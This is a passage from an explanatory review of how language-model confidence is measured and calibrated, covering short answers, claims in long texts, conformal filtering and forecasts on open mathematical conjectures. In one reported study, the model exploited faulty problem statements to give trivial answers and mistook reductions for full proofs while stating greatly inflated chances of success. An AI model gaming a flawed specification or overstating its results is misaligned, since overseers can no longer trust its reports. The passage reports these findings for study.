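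Token-probability confidence needs only one run, but someone has to choose which tokens count. Suppose a model asked to judge a claim gives a probability of 0.70 to "Yes", 0.05 to "Sure", 0.10 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.03 to irrelevant words. Its confidence is 0.70 if only "Yes" counts and 0.75 if "Sure" counts too. It is 0.88 if we also drop the words that mean neither yes nor no and rescale (0.75 / 0.85). Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last one ignores "Probably", which clearly expresses a view of the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "Probably" with a 70% chance of saying "Yes". Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

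### One contested question, three numbers

Suppose a scientist asks a model whether methods that detect deception in today's models will still work on much more capable ones. The model answers "No" in all 50 samples but states a confidence of 60%. When the scientist shows the model its answer and asks whether that answer is right, the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9.

From the 50 samples, the scientist can expect the model to give the same answer tomorrow with the same prompt and settings, because 50 "No" answers in a row would have a probability below 5% if the model gave "No" less than 94% of the time. The 0.9 supports a similar prediction about one word in one context. Only the 60% is a stated chance of being right, and it is reliable only if the model's stated confidence is calibrated on similar questions.

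The three numbers are consistent with each other. A person who thought "No" was 60% likely and had to choose one answer would choose "No" every time, and would call it true when asked. But a model that was certain of "No" and had learned to understate its confidence could produce the same numbers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) says that a language model "has no single probability for an answer".

The best number to use depends on how often answers like this one are right. If they are right less than 75% of the time, the stated 60% has the best expected Brier score. Between 75% and 95%, the 0.9 does best, and above 95%, the sampled 100% does. So the scientist needs a rough idea of the model's accuracy on such questions to choose between the readings, but hoped to learn that accuracy from the readings themselves.

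### The same answers under different prompts

Early comparisons disagreed about the best way to read a model's confidence. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' probabilities. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. The models they tested are long out of date, but more recent work suggests why such comparisons can disagree.

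Kim and Kang tested how the text before an answer affects its token probability, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed. Across 20 combinations of model and data set, the token probability averaged 0.149 and was usually too low when the answer followed the question alone. When the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, the token probability averaged 0.732 and was always too high. The average expected calibration error was almost the same in both cases (0.309 and 0.308), although the errors were in opposite directions.

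Token probability also ranked answers better after the original prompt than after the bare question. Its average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, with stated confidence in between at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the reading with the higher AUROC changed, and the difference was statistically clear in both contexts. Most of the shift came from the instructions in the prompt, and moving the word "Answer:" from the question to the start of the reply made little difference.

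This complicates the view that the ranking carries over and only the level needs recalibrating. The ranking changed with the prompt even though the questions and answers stayed the same, so any claim that it carries over has to specify the prompt. Recalibration also depends on the prompt, because a curve for one context did not work in the other. The main tests used short factual answers and models with seven to nine billion parameters, though the shift also appeared in models with up to 72 billion. When the models chose from listed options, the reading with the better AUROC never changed.

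### Stated and behavioural confidence

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares what models state with how they behave, using predictions registered in advance. It tests five small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics.

Ghosh and colleagues first asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. If the three formats measure the same thing, they should rank the answers similarly. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, but the correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

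In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. A model with probability q of being right averages 3q − 2 points by answering, so answering scores higher than passing when q is above two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 27% of those. In those passes, either the stated confidence or the decision to pass did not reflect the model's chance of being right.

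They also compared stated confidence (from the five labels) with sampled confidence and with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity before the model answers. The results below cover 842 questions, after recalibration for each model and question set.

| Reading | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
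| Sampled | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampled confidence had the worst ECE but the best Brier score, because it separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Stated confidence had a low ECE mainly because recalibration had moved it close to the base rate. Some of the resolution in all three rows probably comes from differences between the question sets, since a reading can gain resolution by being lower on a hard set than on an easy one.

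Ghosh and colleagues also predicted that disagreements between stated confidence and the other two readings would fall into distinct types that depended on features of the question and recurred across models and question sets. The data did not support this. With a cutoff of 0.5, they found 90 answers with low stated but high behavioural confidence, and only 9 of the opposite kind. All 90 came from just two combinations of model and question set, so they are weak evidence that the models are too modest in general. The cutoff also created much of the imbalance, because recalibrated stated confidence rarely exceeded 0.5. Without the cutoff, the average difference between stated and sampled confidence was −0.006. Features such as the question's length or the presence of digits did not predict this difference, so, at least in these models, a scientist could not tell from a question's wording which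 reading would be higher.

### Confidence in its own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with one option given as the answer. In one version the answer appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and in the other the user supplied it. The models then rated the chance that the answer was right.

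With every method, the models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "True", 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a choice of words from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The models rated all four options in both versions, including options they would never have chosen, so the content of the answers can't explain the gap. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having produced an answer as evidence for it. They recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which improved calibration. In the deception example, this would lower the 0.9 to about 0.74 if the effect were of average size.

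Small changes in an answer's form also affect a model's confidence. When Kim and Kang gave models two correct forms of the same trivia answer, the models were 11 points more confident in the data set's standard form than in an accepted alternative. The difference in confidence between a right answer and a plausible wrong one was only 6 points. On an open question, a model may therefore rate a hypothesis higher because the scientist has phrased it in the usual terms.

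### Checks that need no answer key

The options in a multiple-choice question exclude one another, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found average totals of 198% to 315% for the model's "own" answers, depending on the method, and 135% to 243% for answers from the user.

This kind of error is visible even if nobody knows the right answer. Let a be a model's confidence in "yes" and b its confidence in "no". Whichever is right, the two errors add up to a + b − 1, so the mean squared error is at least

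((a + b − 1) / 2)²

With four options, the excess over 100% is divided by four instead of two, so confidences totaling 315% guarantee an average Brier score of at least (2.15 / 4)² ≈ 0.29, whichever option is marked correct. Giving every option 25% would score 0.19. A scientist can apply the same test to an unsettled question by asking the model separately for its confidence in each side.

The test can expose bad probabilities, but a model can pass it and still be wrong, for example by giving 99% to "yes" and 1% to "no" when the answer is "no". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a failure can mean either that the model's beliefs break the rules of probability or that the measurement method doesn't capture them accurately. A model that gives incoherent probabilities may still have beliefs, since people's probability judgments are incoherent too.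 *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-4 breaking the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors.

### Stability on contested and value-laden questions

On questions of value, researchers often measure whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded the value-laden sentences in clinical cases and found that three frontier models changed their decisions in fewer than 9% of cases on average, even when every word in those sentences was different. Rerunning the original cases without rewording them changed 3% of decisions.

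Stability can vary with the subject. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values models expressed in short answers with those in long arguments, sampling ten long arguments per question. The long arguments agreed with one another more on everyday moral dilemmas than on opinion questions about topics like technology, crime and politics. Debates about AI safety are closer to the opinion questions.

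A model can be stable in this way without being calibrated, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model gives the same answer to each of 100 contested yes-or-no questions under every rewording, and 50 of the answers turn out to be right. Its sampled confidence is 100%, its accuracy is 50%, and its ECE is 0.5. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that high consistency across paraphrases often came with low accuracy on ordinary test questions. A model can also be unstable and calibrated, if the answers it gives 70% of the time are right 70% of the time.

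Instability limits accuracy. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and the model's answer changes with the wording, one of the two answers is wrong. A model that changes 9% of its answers between two wordings must have an average error rate of at least 4.5% across them. This limit doesn't apply when a decision depends on values and no answer is simply correct. In those cases, sampled confidence measures only how strongly the model favors one answer.

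A model's stated confidence can be consistent without indicating whether its answers are right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models made judgments about authors' ages. Some models were consistently more confident than others, but for five of the six, stated confidence either did not indicate which answers were right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Differences in confidence between models on this task would therefore mostly tell a scientist which model gave the answer.

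### Do models have degrees of belief?

The three readings might disagree because they are imperfect measurements of one underlying confidence, or because the model has no underlying confidence to measure. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean literally that it has a credence, or degree of belief, of 75%. On their account, a credence is a mental state that, together with an agent's preferences, causes the agent's behaviour.

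Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. Classifiers can use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But the information about truth in that activity might not work like a belief or come in degrees. Even if models have credences, the problems with chance, settings and wording could make all three readings unreliable measures of them.

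One experimental reply comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), in which four models answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to decline. A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the alternative explanations tested. The researchers then altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3, using the average difference in activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. The model declined less often when they pushed its activity towards high confidence, and more often when they pushed it towards low confidence.

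They also found that token probability and stated confidence each helped predict when a model would decline to answer. The model's internal activity just before the answer contained more information about confidence than either of them. This supports the idea that both imperfectly measure one richer internal state, and it fits the causal role that Keeling and Street require.

However, Kumaran and colleagues chose the high-confidence and low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the pattern they added may have contained some tendency to decline as well as confidence. Their results also may not hold for smaller models, since stated percentages hardly predicted passing in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues.

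Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) offer a philosophical reply in *Are language models rational?*. They start from the idea that being false makes a belief defective, but not an act of imagination. A base model's internal states serve to predict text. A false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better, so these states are not beliefs. Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of what the states are for. Hofweber and colleagues define the strength of such beliefs by next-token probabilities, which would make the token reading the right one in principle. They still need a rule for converting token probabilities into confidence in claims, and Keeling and Street's objections apply to that step.

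If this account is right, the models with beliefs are not the best-calibrated ones, because the post-training that can produce beliefs also tends to make models overconfident. A model can pass a calibration test without having beliefs, but on an open question, the case for trusting its stated confidence depends on what produces it. Even on Hofweber and colleagues' account, a model's internal states may not aim at truth on open questions, because nobody can check which answers to reward.

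## Confidence in the separate claims of a long text

A scientist who asks a model about an open research problem usually gets a report, not a one-line answer. The report may describe twenty experiments, interpret some of them and end with a recommendation. Some of its claims will be right and others wrong, so the scientist can't use a single confidence level for the whole text to decide which ones to check. Researchers have therefore begun to measure calibration claim by claim.

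### Splitting and checking a text

Researchers usually test calibration on a long text in four steps. A language model first splits the text into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two claims. A checking model then searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim and labels the claim true or false. Next, the researchers measure the tested model's confidence in each claim. Finally, they compare the confidences with the labels, using the same measures as for short answers.

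The confidence in the whole text is often just the average confidence in its claims, which researchers compare with the share of claims that are true. This comparison can hide large errors. Suppose a text contains ten claims, of which eight are true. The model gives a confidence of 0.6 to five claims that are all true, and 1.0 to the other five, of which three are true. Its average confidence is 0.8, exactly the share of true claims. But the ECE for the separate claims is

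0.5 · |1.0 − 0.6| + 0.5 · |0.6 − 1.0| = 0.4

The model is underconfident about half of the claims and overconfident about the other half, and the two errors cancel in the average. Its ranking is also worse than random, with an AUROC of 0.19. Both false claims have a confidence of 1.0, so no true claim ranks above them. A scientist who checked the claims with the lowest confidence first would work through five true ones before reaching an error.

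### Calibration of claims in older models

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measured calibration on separate claims in seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families, all now old. The models wrote biographies of 500 people, answered 1,140 questions on 38 topics from the LongFact set, and described 7,917 subjects from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o split the texts into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search.

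The most robust measure of confidence used sampling. The model writes several more texts from the same prompt, and its confidence in a claim is the share of those texts that support it. This method's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.06 and 0.14 for every model and data set. That is much better than some alternatives, which had errors above 0.4 on biographies, but still far from good calibration.

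One of the poor alternatives left out any text that didn't mention the claim. Suppose that of 20 further texts, 6 support a claim, 2 contradict it and 12 don't mention it. The claim's confidence is 6/20 = 0.3 if all the texts count, and 6/8 = 0.75 if only the texts that mention it do. For the smaller Llama 3 model's biographies, counting every text gave an ECE of 0.100, and leaving out those that didn't mention the claim gave 0.374. Omission was therefore useful evidence that a claim was doubtful. It may be less useful for research reports, where a model can omit a sound point because there are many others to make.

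The calibration of stated confidence, which the models gave as a rating from 0 to 10, varied much more with the subject. The smallest Qwen2 model had an ECE of 0.415 on biographies and 0.035 on LongFact, but its AUROC was about the same on both (0.642 and 0.626). We would expect this pattern if the model rated nearly every claim highly and more of the LongFact claims were true. Larger models gave better ratings. The ECE on biographies fell to 0.114 for the largest Qwen2 model, whereas size made little difference to sampled confidence.

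The study also confirms that averaging hides errors in practice. It gives the ECE for both claims and whole texts in 45 combinations of model, data set and reading, and the ECE was higher for claims in 41 of them. In the most extreme case, it was 0.248 for claims and 0.083 for whole texts. The Brier score showed the same pattern, but that is less informative. If all texts have the same number of claims, the Brier score can't be higher for whole texts than for claims, because the square of an average gap is never larger than the average of the squared gaps.

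When the researchers asked models about individual claims, confidence tended to fall from the beginning of the text to the end. Sampled confidence was lowest in the middle, probably because openings and endings contain general statements, such as that a person is famous, which recur from one sample to the next. If the same happens in research reports, a concluding sentence could get high sampled confidence because it is vague, even if the findings before it are doubtful.

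### From short answers to long texts

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested the same two models on trivia and on the claims in biographies. They suspected that models tend to accept claims about unfamiliar subjects. For example, a model that has never heard of Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

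Their method, DINCO, uses such contradictions to correct the confidence. The model generates competing claims and gives its confidence in each one separately. If these and the original confidence add up to more than 1, the method divides the original confidence by the total. With only the two birth years above, the result is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, and adding other plausible years would lower it further. Competing claims count for less if they overlap with each other or don't contradict the original. DINCO then averages the corrected figure with sampled confidence.

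The token-probability rows below use the probability of "Yes" when the model judges a claim.

| Model and reading | ECE, trivia | ECE, biographies | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, token probability | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3 8B, sampled | 0.236 | 0.162 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3 8B, DINCO | 0.097 | 0.076 | 0.879 | 0.767 |
| Gemma 3 4B, token probability | 0.300 | 0.527 | 0.702 | 0.683 |
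| Gemma 3 4B, sampled | 0.303 | 0.197 | 0.713 | 0.787 |
| Gemma 3 4B, DINCO | 0.121 | 0.172 | 0.817 | 0.793 |

On trivia, token probability and sampled confidence had almost the same ECE in each model. On biographies, token probability was worse by 0.27 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemma. You therefore couldn't have told from the trivia results which of the two to use for a long text. This counts against the view that calibration is a general ability. The intermediate view fits these results better, at least for sampled confidence, whose ranking held up on biographies in both models. The biographies differ from the trivia in subject and difficulty as well as length, so we can't attribute the whole change to length.

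DINCO's correction is attractive for open questions because it needs no answer key. A scientist could ask a model for alternatives to any claim in a report on alignment. But alternatives to "this training method works because it removes the incentive to deceive" are much harder to list than alternative birth years, and unlike birth years, several explanations could be true at once.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested two larger commercial models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only on short answers, because checking the claims in their biographies would have cost too much. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that doesn't need token probabilities and applies it to GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The procedure places the model's confidence in each claim on a 14-level scale, converts the level to a number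 and corrects the result with a method such as Platt scaling. All of these models are well behind the best current ones, whose errors may be smaller.

### Training a model to rate its claims

Developers can also train models to give a confidence for each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) does this with small Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. The models reason about a question, list possible claims with a confidence for each, and write an answer from the claims whose confidence is above a chosen threshold.

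Rewarding true claims and accurate confidence together, as RLCR does for single answers, worked badly here. About 95% of the model's confidences ended up above 0.9. Liu and Wang give two reasons. First, as training made more claims true, high confidence became the right choice for most of them. Second, each sampled answer contained different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflected which claims were true rather than how accurate the confidences were.

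They therefore trained for the two goals in separate stages. In one, another model corrects the confidences but leaves the claims unchanged, and the original model learns to prefer the corrected version. A later stage rewards true claims without directly training the confidences.

For the Llama model, this raised AUROC on FactBench, a set of general questions, from 0.541 to 0.667 and lowered the ECE from 0.162 to 0.136. On biographies, the share of true claims rose from 46% to 66%, but the ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the original model's confidence came from token probabilities, while the trained model stated its confidence. The ECE on biographies was 0.438 at the end of the first training stage, when the model already stated its confidence, and then fell to 0.189.

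The reward for true claims has a side effect that matters for research. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so a claim with probability q of being true earns an average of

0.4q − 0.6(1 − q) = q − 0.6

The model does best when it leaves out claims that are less than 60% likely to be true. This is reasonable for a biography, but a report on an open problem should often mention less likely ideas, with suitably low confidence.

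In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also let a model consider doubtful material without putting it in the answer. They used web searches to check each step of a model's reasoning and labelled a step reliable if enough of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the model's answers to remove or tone down whatever came from unreliable steps. Training on these examples taught models to label their own steps and write answers accordingly.

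Each answer's score combined the share of its claims that were supported with the number of supported claims. Leaving out doubtful parts raised the average score of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model across five data sets from 65.6 to 70.6 out of 100. Training the model to decline when unsure lowered it to 30.2. Leaving out doubtful parts therefore preserves much more useful information than refusing to answer. But the score measures accuracy and coverage, so it can't show whether the model's labels are calibrated.

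### From calibrated claims to a conclusion

Even perfectly calibrated claims don't make a calibrated conclusion. Suppose a report's conclusion requires twenty claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Dependence can move this figure in either direction. If all twenty claims rest on the same data set and are either all true or all false, the chance is 0.95. If exactly one claim is always false, and each is equally likely to be that one, the chance is 0. In general, for claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

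max(0, 1 − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

Each claim is true 95% of the time in all three cases, so testing claims separately could not distinguish the cases. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* combines the confidences in a text by taking their average or their minimum. Either would give 0.95 in each case. The minimum is only an upper limit on the chance that every claim in the text is true.

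The conclusion may also be supported even if some of the claims are false. If ten of the claims form one argument for it and the other ten form a separate argument, either argument would be enough. If all the claims are independent, each argument has a 60% chance of having only true claims, and there is an 84% chance that at least one does. A reader therefore has to know how the claims support the conclusion, which a list of confidences doesn't show.

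Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring confidence in the conclusion directly. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long responses from up to 20 open models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. They scored only the final answers, using an answer key. Of four confidence measures, they found only agreement among ten sampled responses to be well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and many models gave "True" a probability near 1 for both right and wrong answers.

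The remaining measure of confidence multiplied the confidences of individual tokens, and it was close to zero for every long response. As with the twenty claims, the product shrinks as more terms are multiplied. A thousand tokens with a confidence of 0.99 each give a product of about 0.00004.

The success of sampled confidence seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that it was no longer well calibrated when models reasoned before answering. Differences in method may explain this. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had models judge each option separately, so when a model's samples agreed that a wrong option was wrong, that counted as a correct judgment. One of their main measures was also the correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands. That correlation would be perfect even if accuracy were always half the confidence, so it is little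 evidence that the confidence values match accuracy.

Müller and colleagues also note that agreement is harder to measure for open-ended answers, because someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Two reports on whether a safety method will work on more capable systems might reach the same main conclusion but differ on every condition attached to it.

### Conformal filtering

Another approach is to delete claims until the rest are probably all true. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed this in 2024, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Their method requires an uncertainty score for each claim and a set of texts whose claims have been labeled as true or false.

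A labelled text's cut-off is the lowest uncertainty score among its false claims. Keeping only the claims that score below it would remove every false one. Suppose there are 99 labelled texts and the user wants an 80% chance that a filtered text contains no false claims. The threshold is then the 80th highest of the 99 cut-offs. In a new text, the filter keeps only the claims whose uncertainty is no higher than this threshold.

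If the new text comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its own cut-off is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the top 80, and in that case every claim the filter keeps is true. The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, though the filter then deletes more claims.

This is a guarantee about the average text. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, tested it on eight subjects, with 300 texts on each. With one threshold for all subjects and a target of 80%, the share of filtered texts without a false claim ranged from 73% (landmarks) to 86% (inventions) for Mistral 7B, and from 65% (artworks) to 88% (films) for Gemma 3 12B. As with calibration, an accurate overall figure can be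 wrong for each subject.

To fix this, they predict from the prompt how strict the threshold should be. This brought every subject to 79–82% for Mistral and 78–81% for Gemma, even though the method was not given the subject of each prompt.

Both versions deleted about 80% of the true claims and kept fewer than five claims per text on average. This is partly because a long text contains many claims that could be wrong. For twenty independent claims to have an 80% chance of all being true, each must be about 98.9% likely to be true, compared with 94.6% for four claims. A research report cut down to four claims might be reliable, but it would rarely contain a whole argument.

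The guarantee also depends on the labelled texts being representative of the new one. All the texts must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. This condition may not hold if the labelled reports cover settled alignment questions and the new report covers an unsettled one. Even on familiar subjects, the guarantee concerns labels from GPT-4o, which can be wrong. Rubashevskii and colleagues found good agreement between these labels and human judgments (an F1 score of 0.898, where 1 is perfect), but they compared only 40 claims.

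### Hedged and vaguer claims

A writer who is unsure of a claim can also keep it and add a word such as "probably". In 2024 Band and colleagues applied this idea, known as linguistic calibration, to long texts. The wording of each statement should reflect how likely it is to be right, so that readers can see which statements are uncertain.

Different readers take the same hedge to mean different probabilities. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent the confidence a sentence conveys as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. Their method corrects the average of the spread with Platt scaling, looks up hedges that convey roughly the corrected spread, and has a language model rewrite the answer with those hedges. They tested it on short-answer questions, so its effect on a long report is still uncertain.

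*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) makes doubtful claims vaguer. If a model's answers to "When did Brexit happen?" include 2020, 2019 and 2016, the method starts from the most common answer, adds the nearest alternatives and writes a claim that covers all of them. It uses labelled examples to set how vague the claims must be to reach a chosen accuracy. The scoring deliberately doesn't penalise vagueness, so accuracy rises partly because vaguer claims are easier to get right.

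Making an uncertain claim less specific could suit a research report better than deleting it. A model may be able to support "the method reduces deception" but not "the method halves the rate of deception". But vagueness can make a claim useless. "The method may affect deception in some systems" is almost certainly true, and it gives a scientist no reason to run one experiment instead of another.

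### Claims that the checkers leave out

These methods all need labels for training or testing, and the labels come from Wikipedia, web searches or answer keys, so the methods measure calibration on questions with known answers, as trivia tests do. Many sentences in a research report can be checked against a known answer, such as "the experiment used three models". But there is often no known answer for the most important sentences, such as "these results suggest that the method will keep working on more capable systems".

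Researchers tend to exclude interpretive claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* covers only factual accuracy because it can be judged objectively. Liu and Wang exclude interpretation during training, by giving a whole answer a negative reward if an automatic judge finds that its claims are not verifiable enough. A model trained this way learns to avoid interpretation, so its calibration scores cover only the claims that remain.

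An interpretive sentence that reaches the checker may still get the wrong label. A search can fail to find support for a claim because the claim is false or because nobody has studied it. In Liu and Wang's training data, the target confidence is above 0.8 for claims with support, about 0.5 where the evidence is inconclusive and near 0 for claims without support. A correct new hypothesis would probably get one of the two lower targets. A contested claim could get too high a target if the search finds a page that supports it and misses the pages that disagree.

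Splitting a text can also remove the reasoning that connects its claims. The instructions in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* specify self-contained claims of at most 15 words. Suppose a report states that a safety method failed on a larger model and therefore must have relied on a weakness of the smaller one. A checker given the failure and the weakness as separate claims could label both correctly without testing whether the failure is good evidence of the weakness, which is the step a scientist would most want to check.

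## Confidence in proofs and open mathematical conjectures

A mathematical proof is also a long text made of separate claims, but a checker can test both the claims and the steps between them. Researchers can therefore compare a model's confidence with outcomes even on problems that nobody had solved when the model stated its confidence.

Studies have tested both how well a model predicts whether it will solve a problem and how well it judges whether a proof it has written is correct. A model might badly overestimate its chances beforehand and still detect a missing step in its finished proof.

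### Forecasts on 100 open conjectures

The most direct test of forecasts made before an attempt is *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, by Ayush Khaitan and colleagues. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. Half were little known and half better known. The model chose conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and gave a probability of success for each. Instances of the same model then worked on the list until 1 September, using web searches, computer algebra and reviews by other instances. Every solution that counted also has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

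Thirteen conjectures were dropped, eight because they already had solutions when the model made its forecasts and five because their statements were faulty. In two of those five, the model exploited a missing condition to give a correct answer to the question as written. For example, it set a parameter to zero, which made the equation true of every function.

The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 conjectures, or 10.3%. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes.

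| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and always stating the base rate would have scored

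(9 / 87) · (78 / 87) ≈ 0.093

although nobody knew the base rate in advance. If calibration were a general ability, the forecast success rate should have been close to the actual one. For this model and this field, it was six times too high.

The model chose the problems using its own forecasts, but this would not make a calibrated model look overconfident. If its 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, they still do after someone discards every forecast below 50%. The selection only means that the study can't be used to check how often the model's low forecasts would have come true.

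A different kind of selection probably did contribute. A conjecture is open because earlier attempts failed or because few people have tried it. A forecaster who sees a promising approach to a well-known conjecture should allow that specialists may have already tried that approach without success. The results fit this explanation, since the model solved eight of the lesser-known conjectures and only one of the better-known ones.

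Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. In a reduction, a mathematician shows that a problem would be solved if some simpler statement were true. The model's only 90% forecast was for a problem that it reduced to inequalities it could not prove. It gave another conjecture 85% and reduced it to the signs of two quantities, which it did not establish.

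### How much the ranking is worth

The forecasts ranked the conjectures better than they predicted the success rate. AUROC was 0.714, and it stayed between 0.66 and 0.72 under other inclusion rules. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance of success, compared with 5 of the other 70.

This fits the view that the ranking carries over but the level does not, though the ranking improves the Brier score only slightly. Murphy's decomposition, applied to the five bands, gives a reliability term of about 0.267 and a resolution of about 0.010. Relabelling each band with its actual success rate would therefore lower the score from 0.35 to 0.083, only slightly better than the 0.093 from always forecasting the base rate. The 0.083 is optimistic because the relabelling uses the same outcomes as the score. Forecasts unrelated to success would show a resolution of about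 0.004 by chance.

With only nine successes, luck could also explain much of the ranking. If the forecasts carried no information and the problems were independent, four or more of the nine successes would rank in the top 17 about 7% of the time.

Some of the problems were also related. One compactness argument solved two of them, and one way of simplifying equations solved three others. These five make up more than half of the successes, and the model gave most of them high forecasts. Counting each linked group of successes once lowers AUROC on the 92 conjectures that were open at the time of the forecasts from 0.718 to about 0.67. Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related problems and got a 95% interval from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the value for random ranking.

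The ranking may also reflect how much effort the model put into each conjecture, which the study doesn't specify. If the model spent longer on the problems it predicted it could solve, the extra effort would have helped those predictions come true.

A forecast of success means little without a stated budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures on a fixed budget, and the model resolved two. After further attempts, some with larger budgets, the total rose to five. The model proved one of the five in all four attempts, but two others in only one of three attempts each. A 30% forecast for one of those two might be reasonable for a single attempt but too low for three.

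The Lean versions reduce doubt about whether the nine solutions are right, but they do not remove it. Lean's mathematical library lacks some of the geometry these problems need, so several of the proofs assume facts that the library can't yet express. The four versions described as essentially free of such assumptions are all for problems outside the nine. If one of the nine solutions were wrong, the success rate would be lower and the model would look even more overconfident.

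### Confidence stated with a proof

A model's confidence in a proof it has just written is a separate matter. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 398 theorems from 138 papers accepted at two theoretical computer science conferences. Models received each theorem with its definitions and the earlier work it cites, but not the published proof, and had to write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

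To measure calibration, they ran each model once on each of the 398 theorems and had it state a confidence between 0 and 1 while it generated the proof. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 then judged each proof, which was accepted if at least two runs passed it. The error below is the root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points, which *Humanity's Last Exam* also uses.

| Model and reasoning effort | Calibration error | Proofs accepted (%) |
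|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 17.3 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 19.1 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 4.3 | 15.6 |
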